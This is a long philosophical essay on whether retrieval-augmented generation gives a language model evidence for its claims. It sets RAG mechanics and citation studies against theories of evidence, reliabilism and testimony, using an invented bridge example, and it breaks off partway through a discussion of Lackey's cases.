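# Whether retrieval augmentation makes a language model's claims evidence-based

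## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what is being asked of it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search adds documents to a language model's input before the model produces an answer. A language model is a program that continues a piece of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training on a very large body of text sets its weights, the numbers that determine which token comes next, and the weights don't change after training. The model therefore lacks yesterday's news and a company's private files, and when it has no answer, it may produce a false one just as fluently. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a survey of the field, add that such a model cannot identify the passage that supports a correct answer, and they describe RAG as the default remedy.

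The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which describes a search component joined to a text generator, with the two trained together. By 2023 the idea had reached the public in products such as Bing Chat and Perplexity, which answered questions in prose with references to web pages (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*).

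For example, someone might ask a RAG system when the Harwick Bridge (an invented bridge) opened, and the system might reply "1932 [2]". The bracketed number refers to the second of three documents the search returned, a page on a local-history website containing the sentence "The Harwick Bridge opened to traffic in 1932."

### From question to cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system's operator collects documents, splits each one into passages and builds an index of the passages. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. Splitting at a fixed length is quick, but Tang and colleagues point out that it can cut a text in the middle of a thought. For example, the bridge page could be split so that the bridge's name is in one passage and "it opened in 1932" is in the next.

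When a question arrives, the system turns it into a search query. It can use the user's exact words, but questions often match poorly with the text that answers them, so many systems have a language model rewrite the question, break it into parts or expand it. One technique, HyDE, has the model write a hypothetical answer and then searches for passages that resemble it, on the theory that a document looks more like an answer than like a question. But Tang and colleagues note that the search will match the added text whether or not the documents support it. If the hypothetical answer contains "1932", pages with that date can rise in the ranking before the model has read any of them.

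Next a retriever ranks the passages. Sparse retrievers, of which BM25 is the standard, score a passage by the terms it shares with the query, so they miss paraphrases. Dense retrievers convert the query and every passage into vectors (long lists of numbers) and score each passage by the inner product of its vector with the query's. This way, a passage about a bridge's "inauguration" can rank well for a question about its "opening". Both scores measure how well a passage fits the query, not whether it is true.

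Many systems then re-sort the best candidates with a slower, more accurate model before passing a few to the language model. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system with typical numbers, which kept twenty reranked passages per question for later analysis and put five in the model's input. The collection being searched can be enormous. In *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, Irankhah and Ramachandran (2026) describe a system, entered in a shared evaluation of search systems, that searches 553 million documents. It sends out several queries, merges the rankings and has language models judge relevance. On 22 development topics, its first thirty results scored 0.604 on average, where 1 is the ideal ordering, so even an elaborate search gives the model an imperfect selection.

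The model's input now consists of an instruction, the selected passages, each with a number, and the question. Gao and colleagues put two worked demonstrations first, asked for an accurate and concise answer, and listed documents by number and title. Asked when the US broke away from England, the model wrote one sentence that ended with markers for the first two documents and another, about the Treaty of Paris, that ended with a marker for the third. The model generates these markers the same way it generates the words around them. Basic RAG does not guarantee that markers will appear or that they will be correct. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) observe in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a review of 134 papers, that standard RAG needs an added mechanism to give references at all.

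In the simplest systems, the designer fixes this sequence in advance, whereas in a search agent the model issues its own searches over several rounds and determines when to answer.

### The formula

Lewis and colleagues wrote the procedure down as a probability. Let x be the question, y an answer and z a document. Then

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the k documents that the retriever ranks highest (5 or 10 in their training runs). The first factor, p(z | x), is the probability that the retriever assigns to document z given the question. It comes from the inner products just described, rescaled so that better matches get larger shares. The second factor is the probability that the generator produces answer y when it has both the question and that document in front of it. Multiply the two for each document, add up the products, and the result is the probability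 of the answer.

Suppose, with made-up numbers for the bridge, that the retriever gives a probability of 0.5 to document 1, a general history of the town that never mentions the opening. Document 2, which has the sentence about 1932, gets 0.4, and document 3, which gives the date as 1934, gets 0.1. The generator produces "1932" with probability 0.3 given document 1, 0.95 given document 2, and 0.05 given document 3. Weighted by the document probabilities, the total probability of "1932" is 0.15 + 0.38 + 0.005, or 0.535. More than a quarter of that comes from document 1, which contains no date for the bridge.

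The second factor is itself a product, since the generator writes token by token:

p(y | x, z) = Π p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Each token's probability depends on the question, the document and the tokens already written. This version, RAG-Sequence, uses one document at a time for a whole answer. A second version, RAG-Token, sums over the documents separately for each token, so each token can draw on a different document. Lewis and colleagues trained both on pairs of questions and answers, without labels showing which document the retriever should have found. Training therefore rewards the retriever for finding documents that make the expected answer more likely, whether or not those documents are reliable.

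The survey *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) still presents RAG through a retrieval distribution of this kind, but many working systems no longer compute the sum. In *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe a shift towards adding the retrieved text to the question and giving both to a powerful existing model without further training. They write a model without retrieval as y = f(x) and one with retrieval as y = f(x, z). Here z can be several passages at once, and any weighing of them happens inside the network, without the explicit weight that the 2020 formula gives each document.

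### What the weights contribute

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, without any document in its input. An answer produced this way is a closed-book answer. RAG adds documents to the input but keeps the same weights. In Asai and colleagues' notation, the function f is the same in both cases. The weights that would have produced the closed-book answer also process the retrieved passages, and the system has no separate model that uses only the information in the documents.

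The 2020 experiments already showed the mixture. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine questions, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the correct answer. A system that can only copy spans of text would score zero on these. Some of the correct answers may have come from clues in the documents, since a passage can point to an answer without containing it. More direct evidence came from having the system write a quiz clue about Hemingway with five documents to draw on, while tracking which document carried the most weight at each token. One document dominated at the start of "The Sun Also Rises" and another at the start of "A Farewell to Arms", but after the first token of each title the weight spread out again. The researchers suspected that the generator already knew the titles and could complete them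 without the documents. When they gave it only the words "The Sun", with no documents, it completed the title.

Retrieved documents can also dominate the model's answer. The same paper describes a test on 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. The system had to name who held each post, using the same weights with either the 2016 or the 2018 Wikipedia in its index. With the 2016 version, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly. With the 2018 version, it named 68% of the new leaders correctly but only 12% of the 2016 ones.

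Instructions also affect how much a model's answer draws on the retrieved passages and how much on its weights. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model instructed to answer only from the passages it received. Given three true but off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs, even though its accuracy without documents was 83.7% (under a necessarily different instruction). Asked what team Kaepernick played for, it answered the San Francisco 49ers when it had no documents and "Not enough information" when the retrieved passages were off-topic. This limits the claim that RAG output always mixes two sources. The weights don't always supply the facts, though interpreting the passages and abstaining both depend on them.

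Users often can't tell from the output whether the retrieved documents influenced it. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) describe the case in which a retrieved document overlaps with the model's training data. The model can then produce text that agrees with the document entirely from memory, and the output looks the same as if the model had used the document. If the local-history page was in the training data, "1932" might have come from document 2 or from the model's weights.

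### When the citation enters

The marker raises a similar problem, because systems attach citations at different stages. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes citations that the model writes together with the answer from citations that a second pass adds or checks after a draft exists. A system of the first kind has the bridge page in its input when it generates "1932", but a system of the second kind may draft the answer closed-book and then look for a page that agrees with it.

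Gao and colleagues tried this. Their closed-book variant of ChatGPT answered from its weights, and a search then attached the best-matching passage to each statement. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, it scored 38.3 for correctness, close to the 40.4 of a variant that had five passages in its input and cited them as it wrote. But according to an automatic checker, the cited passages fully supported only 26.7% of the closed-book variant's statements, against 73.6% for the other variant.

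The later comparison had the opposite result. In Saxena and colleagues' tests, which used a small open model for nearly all methods, two human annotators found every claim properly backed in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and in 69% of those with citations written along the way. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests differed. Gao and colleagues withheld all documents from the drafting stage, while Saxena and colleagues averaged over several methods and found that retrieval improved citations more than anything else, whether the citations were added during or after writing. On one of Saxena and colleagues' four datasets, the second pass also only had to find a source for an existing statement, which is easier than writing the statement too. Citation quality therefore probably depends on more than timing.

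The timing of retrieval limits where a claim can have come from. A passage found after a closed-book draft cannot have contributed to that draft, however well it supports it. A passage in the input may have contributed, but its presence doesn't prove that it did, because even within a single pass a model can post-rationalize, answering first and then citing whatever seems to fit. *Cited but Unused* (2026) therefore treats the origin of an answer as a separate question. Some designers try to reverse that order. In Irankhah and Ramachandran's system, the model first extracts short claims from the passages, each linked to its source, then composes the answer from them and checks the support at the end.

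### Evidence, testimony, assertion and basing

Evidence for a claim is something that makes the claim more likely to be true. LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning, has an equivalent definition that is easier to apply: an observation is evidence for a theory if it is more likely to occur when the theory is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. If the ratio is above 1, the observation is evidence for the theory. If it is below 1, the observation is evidence against the theory, and if it is exactly 1, the observation is not evidence for or against it.

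The likelihood ratio also measures the strength of the evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one compares two hypotheses by multiplying the prior probability of each by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then dividing one product by the other. Suppose that 1932 and 1934 at first seem equally likely as opening dates for the Harwick Bridge, and that the history site would print "1932" with probability 0.9 if that were the right year and 0.03 if the right year were 1934. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.03, or 30, so even odds become odds of 30 to 1 in favor of 1932. If the site's owner instead filled in missing dates at random, the site would be equally likely to print "1932" in either case. The ratio would then be 1, and the same sentence about the bridge would not be evidence for either date.

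Further information can weaken evidence in two ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) describes using the philosopher John Pollock's terms. A plaque on the bridge that gives the date as 1934 would be a rebutting defeater, because it directly supports a different date. Learning that the site's owner invents dates would be an undercutting defeater, because it removes the reason to trust the page's date without supporting another one. What someone is justified in believing depends on their total evidence, including defeaters, so a passage that looks convincing alone may justify nothing when considered with the other passages.

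Much of what a search returns is testimony, meaning someone's statement that something is so, taken as a reason to believe it. Most readers who learn from the history page that the bridge opened in 1932 have nothing else to go on. Philosophers disagree about what more testimony requires. In C. A. J. Coady's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, the speaker must offer the statement as evidence, have the competence or authority to make it truly, and direct it to people who need evidence on an open question. Elizabeth Fricker drops nearly all of these conditions and restricts neither the subject nor the speaker's relation to it. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes the speaker's side of testimony from the hearer's, which requires only that the audience reasonably take an act of communication as conveying the information. A RAG answer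 could easily count as testimony by Lackey's hearer-side standard and fail Coady's.

Philosophers also disagree about whether testimony works as evidence. Reductionists hold that it does, because the hearer infers that a claim is true from the fact that the speaker said it and from reasons to think she is reliable. Defenders of the assurance view reply that a speaker who tells someone something gives a guarantee, which, unlike evidence such as a fingerprint, supports the claim only because the speaker meant it to. For anyone who holds the assurance view, it matters a great deal whether a language model can give such a guarantee.

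To assert a claim is to put it forward as true in a way that makes the speaker answerable for it. An actor who says on stage that the bridge opened in 1932 does not assert it, and nobody may complain to her if the year is wrong. Most philosophers accept that testifying to something requires asserting it, though Sanford Goldberg denies this. On the majority view, then, if "1932 [2]" is not an assertion by the model, it is not testimony by the model either. It could still be evidence, just as a thermometer's reading is good evidence of the temperature for the person who looks at it, even though the thermometer asserts nothing.

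The last of the four notions is basing, the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone actually holds it. A juror may have seen conclusive fingerprint evidence but believe the defendant guilty only because she dislikes his face. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but she doesn't hold it for that reason, and most epistemologists would deny that it is justified. On the most common analysis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, a belief is based on a reason when the reason causes it in the right way. An example from Alvin Plantinga shows why "in the right way" is needed. A man sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he spills his tea, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helps cause that belief, but it is not his reason for it.

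Some philosophers doubt that evidence must cause a belief for the belief to be based on it. Keith Lehrer imagined a lawyer who finds a sound and complicated proof of his client's innocence, but who believes his client is innocent only because he has faith in tarot cards. Lehrer thought the proof could still give the lawyer knowledge, even though it could not have convinced him without the cards. Alvin Goldman was unconvinced, because he thought the belief was unjustified if the cards alone produced it.

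On Kevin McCain's version of the causal view, roughly, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. This suggests testing a RAG system by removing document 2 from the input, asking again, and checking whether the system still answers "1932". The test is known to miss some causes. If the passage and the model's weights would each have been enough to produce "1932", removing the passage won't change the answer, even if the passage contributed to it. A deeper reservation is that basing is a relation between reasons and beliefs, and how RAG works doesn't establish that a model has beliefs. But one can ask what produced an output without settling that.

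When a system answers "1932 [2]", three views differ on what the user gets along with the date. On the evidence view, the model itself has evidence for its claim, because the passage in its input makes the date more probable and its answer depends on that passage. On the relay view, the model passes on the testimony of whoever wrote the page, and any support for the claim belongs to that person. On the instrument view, the output is a reading for the user to interpret, and the model has asserted nothing.

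## The view that retrieved documents give the model evidence

On the evidence view, a RAG system that answers "1932 [2]" with the local-history page in its input is in much the same position as a person who looked the date up. Feldman and Conee (1985) state in *Evidentialism* that a person's belief is justified when it fits the evidence the person has, and the evidence view has to meet this standard. Few would deny that the history page is evidence for the date, but there is dispute over whether the model has that evidence. Three arguments support the claim that it does, and they establish different things.

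### The argument from testimony

1. Testimony from a reliable source is evidence for what the source asserts.
2. Most of the documents that a search returns are testimony.
3. A claim that rests on evidence is evidence-based, whether the evidence is testimony or the claimant's own observation.
4. Therefore, a model whose claim rests on documents from reliable sources makes an evidence-based claim.

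A comparison with people makes the third premise plausible. A historian who wasn't at the opening of the Harwick Bridge writes about it from newspapers, council minutes and perhaps a diary, all of which are other people's reports. Someone writing an encyclopedia entry may have only the historian's book. If relying on documents meant that a model's claims weren't based on evidence, the same would be true of histories and encyclopedias, and few people would accept that.

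But the historian also has reasons to trust one newspaper more than another. These reasons matter because the first premise comes from reductionism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reductionists require reasons for thinking a speaker reliable that don't ultimately rest on testimony. A person can get such reasons by checking what others say. If a friend says he has a new puppy, one can go to his house and see it, and after enough visits his reports about pets have a track record. A model that has learned from text has few reasons of this kind. It might rate the history site by its reputation or its agreement with other pages, but these are also testimony.

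Humans have a milder version of the same problem. C. A. J. Coady objected that checking Alice's word often means relying on Bill's, and that nobody has time to confirm much history or medicine themselves. Other critics point out that three-year-olds haven't verified enough of their parents' reports to have positive reasons for trusting them, yet they seem to learn from them. If these objections succeed, the reductionist condition is too strict for people, and there is little reason to impose it on a model.

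Dropping the condition creates two problems, though. Non-reductionists think a hearer may believe what someone tells her unless she has a reason to doubt it. Their critics reply that this would justify believing a random blogger, and a careless search will return many pages by such bloggers. Some leading non-reductionists also think the speaker's own evidence justifies the hearer's belief. In RAG, the evidence would then belong to the page's author, which is close to the relay view. The argument from testimony therefore works best for a reductionist who can also show that the model has grounds other than testimony for trusting its sources. A system that can run calculations might be able to check a few claims itself, but probably not claims such as the date a bridge opened.

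### The argument from reliability

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, offered a theory of justification that doesn't require the believer to possess any evidence. He noticed that the ways of forming beliefs that people regard as bad, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, often produce errors, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truths. He proposed that a belief is justified when a reliable process causes it, even if the believer can't give a justification. Applied to RAG, the argument runs as follows:

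1. A claim is justified if the process that produces it reliably yields truths.
2. Retrieval can make a model's answers true more often.
3. Therefore, retrieval can make a model's claims justified when they would not have been otherwise.

Experiments support the second premise, with limits. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-4o 200 science questions, first alone and then with a passage supporting the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 73% to 91.5%. When they rewrote the passages to conflict with the correct information, accuracy fell to 67.5%. They supplied the passages themselves, so the gain shows that good documents can help but not that a search will find them. In Gao and colleagues' test, which did use a search, correctness rose by only about two points.

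Goldman's theory helps explain why the quality of the passages matters so much. Even excellent reasoning can lead from false premises to false conclusions, so he required reasoning only to be conditionally reliable, meaning that enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. The resulting belief is justified only if the input beliefs are also justified. Suppose a model reports its passages accurately 95% of the time, but only 70% of the passages are true. If the two rates are independent, about two-thirds of its answers are accurate reports of true passages (0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665).

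Goldman also considered someone who infers that something is true whenever the Pope asserts it. If the Pope is infallible, this process never fails, but Goldman thought people would not regard the resulting beliefs as justified. He suggested that a process should count as justifying beliefs only if it can take inputs with any content. A system that repeats whatever one excellent encyclopedia contains looks similar to the Pope's follower, because its reliability comes from the encyclopedia. A system that reads whatever the search returns accepts any content, but its reliability depends on the mix of good and bad pages.

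Which process to measure is also unclear. The answer about the bridge came from RAG in general, from this model with this index, and from this model reading amateur history sites. Each of these processes could produce true answers at a different rate. Conee and Feldman raise this problem against reliabilists in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, replies that the right process is the detailed algorithm that turns inputs into outputs, together with the psychological variables that affect how it runs. Engineers can write down a language model's computation exactly, but the same computation produces both careful answers and wild guesses, so applying Lyons's reply would depend heavily on what counts as a psychological variable in a model.

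Even if reliabilists can solve all of these problems, the argument establishes less than the evidence view claims. Reliabilists about testimony deny that evidence is what justifies the hearer's belief, and a thermometer can be reliable without having any evidence about the weather. The processes in Goldman's theory also produce beliefs, so the argument covers a model only if the model has beliefs or if someone can defend extending the theory from beliefs to claims.

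### The argument from inference

A RAG system can do more than pass on other people's statements. Suppose a history page gives 1932 as the year the Harwick Bridge opened, and a second page, about local boats, contains the sentence "The ferry made its last crossing two years before the bridge opened." If a user asks when the ferry stopped, a model with both pages in its input can answer 1930. Neither page contains that date, and the two authors may never have worked it out.

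1. A relay passes on only the claims that its sources have made.
2. A model can draw a conclusion from several documents that none of them states.
3. The support for that conclusion comes from the documents taken together, and the model is what puts them together.
4. Therefore, the model is not merely a relay, and it has evidence for the conclusion.

Combining the pages also changes the strength of the support. Together they guarantee the conclusion only if both are right. If each page has a 0.9 probability of being right and the two are independent, both are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If they aren't independent, that probability can be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9. Neither page alone is therefore enough to determine how confident to be that the answer is 1930.

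Still, combining documents does not necessarily mean having evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a 2002 report by the United Nations Population Commission, which had 47 members. The report contained a new claim that nobody had inferred, which was that the population had risen in North America, stayed the same in Central America and declined in South America. Members had researched different regions without sharing their findings, so none of them had evidence for the combined claim until the report came out.

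A RAG system could likewise combine two pages into a new statement without having evidence for it. The ferry question also requires subtraction, but a pocket calculator can subtract 2 from 1932 without having any evidence about ferries. The argument from inference is therefore a strong objection to the relay view but a weaker argument for the evidence view. It shows that no single source supplied all the support for 1930. A user who reads both pages clearly has that support, but showing that the model has it too requires a further argument.

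### GopherCite and the hope of self-supporting answers

GopherCite, a DeepMind system, is an early attempt to make a model's claims evidence-based by having it find and quote its own support. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, to answer a question and then quote a passage from a page that Google Search had found. They could restrict the model's quotes to text that appeared word for word in the source, which prevented invented quotations.

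Human raters marked an answer as plausible if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and as supported if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The researchers first trained GopherCite to imitate answers that passed both tests. They then trained a reward model on about 33,000 rated pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights toward outputs that score well, to raise GopherCite's predicted ratings. The best results came from generating 16 or 64 candidate answers and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. On the short factual questions, this worked better without the reinforcement learning.

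Raters found the system's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that asked for an explanation. Reference answers with evidence chosen by people scored 83.5% on the factual questions. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions on which its answers had the lowest predicted scores, its results rose above 90% on the remaining factual questions and above 80% on the remaining explanation questions.

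The results were much worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Raters judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but in a separate evaluation only 22.2% counted as truthful and informative. GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also said that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, and quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Menick and colleagues point out that the format of answering with a quotation encourages such errors. If no page states that Red Bull cannot make wings grow, the model cannot support the true answer with a quotation.

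The GopherCite paper acknowledges other limits. Web pages can be unreliable, and even Wikipedia contains errors. A quotation can be cherry-picked, for example from a study that several others failed to replicate. The reward model could not easily detect this because its input contained the quotation but not the rest of the page. GopherCite also gave only one quotation per answer, and its usual procedure drew each candidate answer from a single document, so it was badly suited to questions like the one about the ferry. Some true claims have no short quotation to support them. Supporting "No US President was ever an AI researcher," for example, would require checking the occupation of every president.

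GopherCite wrote its answer first and the quotation second, and Menick and colleagues did not try to guarantee that the quotation reflected why the model had given the answer. The source document was already in the input, so it may well have shaped the answer. But the raters judged whether a reader had been given enough evidence. Training a model to meet that standard teaches it to supply evidence to people, and a high score doesn't establish that the model had any evidence itself.

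### Having a text and having evidence

All three arguments face the objection that a text can be in a model's input without being the model's evidence. Beddor, in *Prospects for Evidentialism*, distinguishes between a fact being evidence and a person having that evidence. In his example, a tree has 52 rings, which is excellent evidence that it is 52 years old, but Clara doesn't have this evidence because she has never seen the tree or heard anything about it. A critic of the evidence view could add that a passage in a model's input is like a report about the tree that Clara carries in her bag but can't read.

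Answering the critic requires an account of what it takes to possess evidence, and philosophers haven't agreed on one even for people. Beddor reviews the main candidates. If believing something were enough to have it as evidence, a man who groundlessly believes that he will be president would have conclusive evidence that he will. The same rule would let a model's confident error count as evidence for itself. Requiring the belief to be justified blocks this, but it is circular for anyone who wants to explain justification in terms of evidence.

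Timothy Williamson's stricter account limits a person's evidence to what the person knows. On this account, a page with the wrong date would not give a reader that date as evidence, though the reader could still know that the page contained it. On another account, all evidence ultimately consists of experiences, so a model would need experiences to have any evidence. Showing that a model has experiences is much harder than showing anything the three arguments assume. Beddor questions why only experiences should play this role, since blood pressure also reliably indicates facts about health.

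The account most favorable to models counts any reliably formed belief as evidence. If a model reliably forms the belief that the history page gives 1932, that belief would be part of its evidence, and the argument from reliability would show that the model has evidence as well as justification. Laurence BonJour's objection to reliabilism applies here too. He imagined Norman, who believes that the president is in New York because of a reliable clairvoyant power he doesn't know he has. BonJour thought Norman's belief was unjustified, and a model's beliefs about what it reads might be unjustified for the same reason.

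It is also unclear how much information counts as evidence at one time. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, distinguishes restrictive views, on which only what a person is consciously thinking about counts, from inclusive views, which also count stored memories. Someone who holds an inclusive view and counts the passages in a model's input as evidence would need a reason to exclude the information in its weights. Without one, answers given without retrieval might also be supported by evidence, and retrieval would be less distinctive than the evidence view suggests.

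### The functional reply

Defenders of the evidence view can reply by defining belief in terms of what it does. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as believing a statement when it gives the statement high confidence compared with the alternatives. A model would believe that the bridge opened in 1932 if it were much more confident in 1932 than in other years. A passage would then be the model's evidence if it changed the model's confidence in the way evidence should. This answers the comparison with Clara's bag, because a report she can't read doesn't change what she believes about the tree.

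Fierro and colleagues also describe a stricter kind of belief, in which a model believes a statement only if it also believes everything that follows from the statement and nothing that contradicts it. A model may fail this requirement by naming Berlin as the capital of Germany and then Hamburg when the question is reworded. But people don't believe every consequence of their beliefs either, so a defender of the view that retrieved documents give the model evidence can reasonably propose a weaker requirement.

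Kim and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in an answer rises when the model is given a passage that supports the answer, falls when the passage counts against it, and stays the same when the passage is irrelevant.

The models did well when the passages were good. GPT-4o's average stated confidence on the science questions rose from 0.925 to 0.986 with a correct passage. But it fell to 0.861 with a passage from an unrelated question, when it should have stayed the same. Passages that gave the correct answer based only on a guess or a vague memory raised accuracy to 88%, almost as high as the good passages did. In another test, every passage contained the correct answer, and the models stated higher confidence when the support for it was stronger, such as an authoritative source instead of an anonymous post.

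On arithmetic problems, misleading passages raised the older GPT-3.5's stated confidence from 0.74 to 0.931 while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure, because confidence should fall when a passage conflicts with the correct answer. But the result is harder to interpret, since the models were rating their confidence in whatever answer they had just given. A student who trusts a wrong worked solution also becomes more confident in her answer, because she has misleading evidence. The experiments therefore support the functional reply for clear, relevant passages, but much less consistently for others. Both models are several generations old, so newer ones may respond differently.

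Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, define an epistemic AI agent as an entity that can pursue epistemic goals, such as acquiring information and avoiding error, without sustained human input, and that actively shapes the information environment around it. A system could meet this definition and still be wrong most of the time, so meeting it doesn't show that the system's claims are justified. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge a dispute over whether AI systems have justified beliefs but set it aside, arguing that the systems' effects matter more for ethics and safety. They add, citing Goldman, that on reliabilist views a system can yield justified outputs without understanding truth, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. But Goldman's 1979 theory is about beliefs, so applying it to outputs needs a separate argument.

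Functional belief helps the three arguments to different degrees. A reductionist needs the model to be confident both that the history site gives 1932 and that the site is reliable. A model can easily be confident about what is on a page in its input, but its grounds for trusting the site are still mostly testimony. The argument from reliability doesn't require the model to possess evidence, but Goldman's theory does require a process that outputs beliefs, and functional beliefs meet that requirement.

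The argument from inference is strengthened most, because we can now distinguish a model that has evidence from a calculator. Suppose a third page reveals that the article about the ferry was a hoax. A person who had evidence for 1930 would lose confidence in that date but remain confident that the bridge opened in 1932, whereas a calculator would still return 1930. If a model's confidence changes as the person's does across many such cases, it has the evidence in the functional sense, and a critic who still denies this must explain what else having evidence requires.

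## The view that the model only passes on what its sources say

Suppose the owner of the local-history website found in the council minutes that the Harwick Bridge opened in 1932. He has good evidence for that date. On the relay view, a model that reads his page and answers "1932 [2]" only passes his testimony on to the user, and any justification she gets for believing the date comes from him. The view applies only to documents in the model's input while it answers. If the date came from the model's weights, the owner contributed nothing to the answer, even if the citation points to his page.

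A good way to argue for the view is to keep the model's answer the same and change the evidence behind it. Suppose a user asks for a date, and the model repeats it from a web page whose author found it in council minutes. If the author had instead guessed the date and happened to be right, the model would give the same answer, but the user would have only a secondhand lucky guess. If the author had used the minutes but a different model had reported the page equally well, the user's position seems not to change. So what the user gets appears to depend on the author, and the model matters only because it could omit or distort what the page says.

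### Passing on knowledge

Many philosophers think testimony between people works this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides their position, the transmission view, into two principles. The first is that a hearer comes to know something if the speaker knows it and the hearer believes it on the basis of her testimony, with no undefeated reason to doubt it. The second is that a hearer can know something on the basis of a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it. Supporters compare testimony to memory, since remembering something doesn't seem to give a person knowledge he never had before.

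The inheritance view similarly holds that the hearer's belief is justified by whatever evidence justifies the speaker's. In an example from David Owens, someone proves a theorem and tells another person that it is true. On this view, the proof justifies the second person's belief. Likewise, the council minutes would support the user's belief about the bridge even if she had never heard of them.

If this view means that the user literally inherits her sources' evidence, it runs into trouble when there are several sources. Suppose two detectives each say that exactly one person stole the curry from a restaurant. One has excellent evidence that Steph did it alone, and the other has excellent evidence that Seth did. A hearer who knows only what they said seems justified in believing that there was one thief. But if she inherited both sets of evidence, they would conflict, and she would no longer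 have good reason to believe that. A search can likewise return pages whose authors agree for incompatible reasons. Defenders of the view should therefore say that the user's justification depends on the authors' evidence, without saying that she acquires all of it.

If the model counts as the speaker and models know nothing, the second transmission principle also implies that no one can gain knowledge from a model's testimony, so the user who asks about the bridge doesn't learn when it opened. On the relay view, the speaker is the website's owner, who does know. An advantage of this view is that someone can hold both that models know nothing and that people learn things by using them.

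### The creationist teacher

Jennifer Lackey's best-known objection to the second principle is about a teacher named Stella. Stella has read the textbooks on evolution, but she is a creationist and doesn't believe that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She teaches it to her fourth-grade class anyway, and the children believe her. Lackey thinks the children come to know it, even though Stella doesn't know it herself because she doesn't believe it.

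If Stella's disbelief doesn't stop her pupils from learning, a model's lack of beliefs needn't stop its users from learning either. Stella does differ from a model in other ways, since she has a mind and could probably tell if a page of the textbook were missing. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers when this helps answer a question, while keeping track of which similarities the comparison needs. Here it seems to need only that the model reports its sources as accurately as Stella reports the textbook.

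In *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, Baggio thinks the comparison holds. He compares Stella with HealthBot-X, an imaginary medical system that has no beliefs but suggests a rare disease that a patient's doctors had missed. In both cases, he argues, people learn because the source handles reliable information competently.

The principles in Baggio's title state what must already be known for someone to gain knowledge by inference or testimony. For inference, if someone knows a conclusion solely because she competently inferred it from a premise, she knows the premise. For testimony, if someone knows something solely on the basis of a speaker's testimony, the speaker knows it. The testimony principle is very close to the second transmission principle, but because of the word "solely", it is a threat only to users who don't check the source. A user who opens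 the cited page and reads the sentence about 1932 no longer relies solely on the model, so the principle doesn't rule out her knowing the date.

Baggio argues that AI systems can produce knowledge in their users that the systems themselves lack. He argues that inference can also produce knowledge from a premise that isn't known. In an example he takes from Warfield, a man whose watch shows 2:58 p.m. concludes that he isn't late for a meeting at 7. The time is actually 2:57, so his premise is false, but he still knows that he isn't late. According to Baggio, this is because if the man discovered the error, he could reach the same conclusion from the true premise that it is about 2:58.

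The relay theorist can answer that Stella is a relay. The children learn from the scientists whose work is in the textbook, and Stella only delivers it. Baggio describes a weaker principle that fits this answer. It requires only the first person in a chain of testimony to know the claim.

Baggio repeats two of Lackey's replies to the idea that Stella is a mere conduit. The first is that a creationist could also have written the textbook, and the children would still learn from it. The second is that people would credit Stella with teaching evolution if she believed in it, so it begs the question to withhold credit just because she doesn't. I don't find either reply decisive against the relay view.

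A textbook by a creationist would still draw on biologists who did know, so it would only add one more step between them and the reader. People can also thank a messenger, whether or not she believes the message, while agreeing that the news came from someone else.

Another of Lackey's cases is harder for the relay theorist because even the original speaker lacks knowledge. An eye doctor tells Persia that her eye drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. He is wrong, but she has no reason to think so. She ignores him, sees a badger in the parking lot and tells her friend Fred about it. Persia doesn't know that there was a badger, because she should have distrusted her eyes. Fred has heard nothing about the drops and has good reason to trust her, so he does seem to know that there was a badger.

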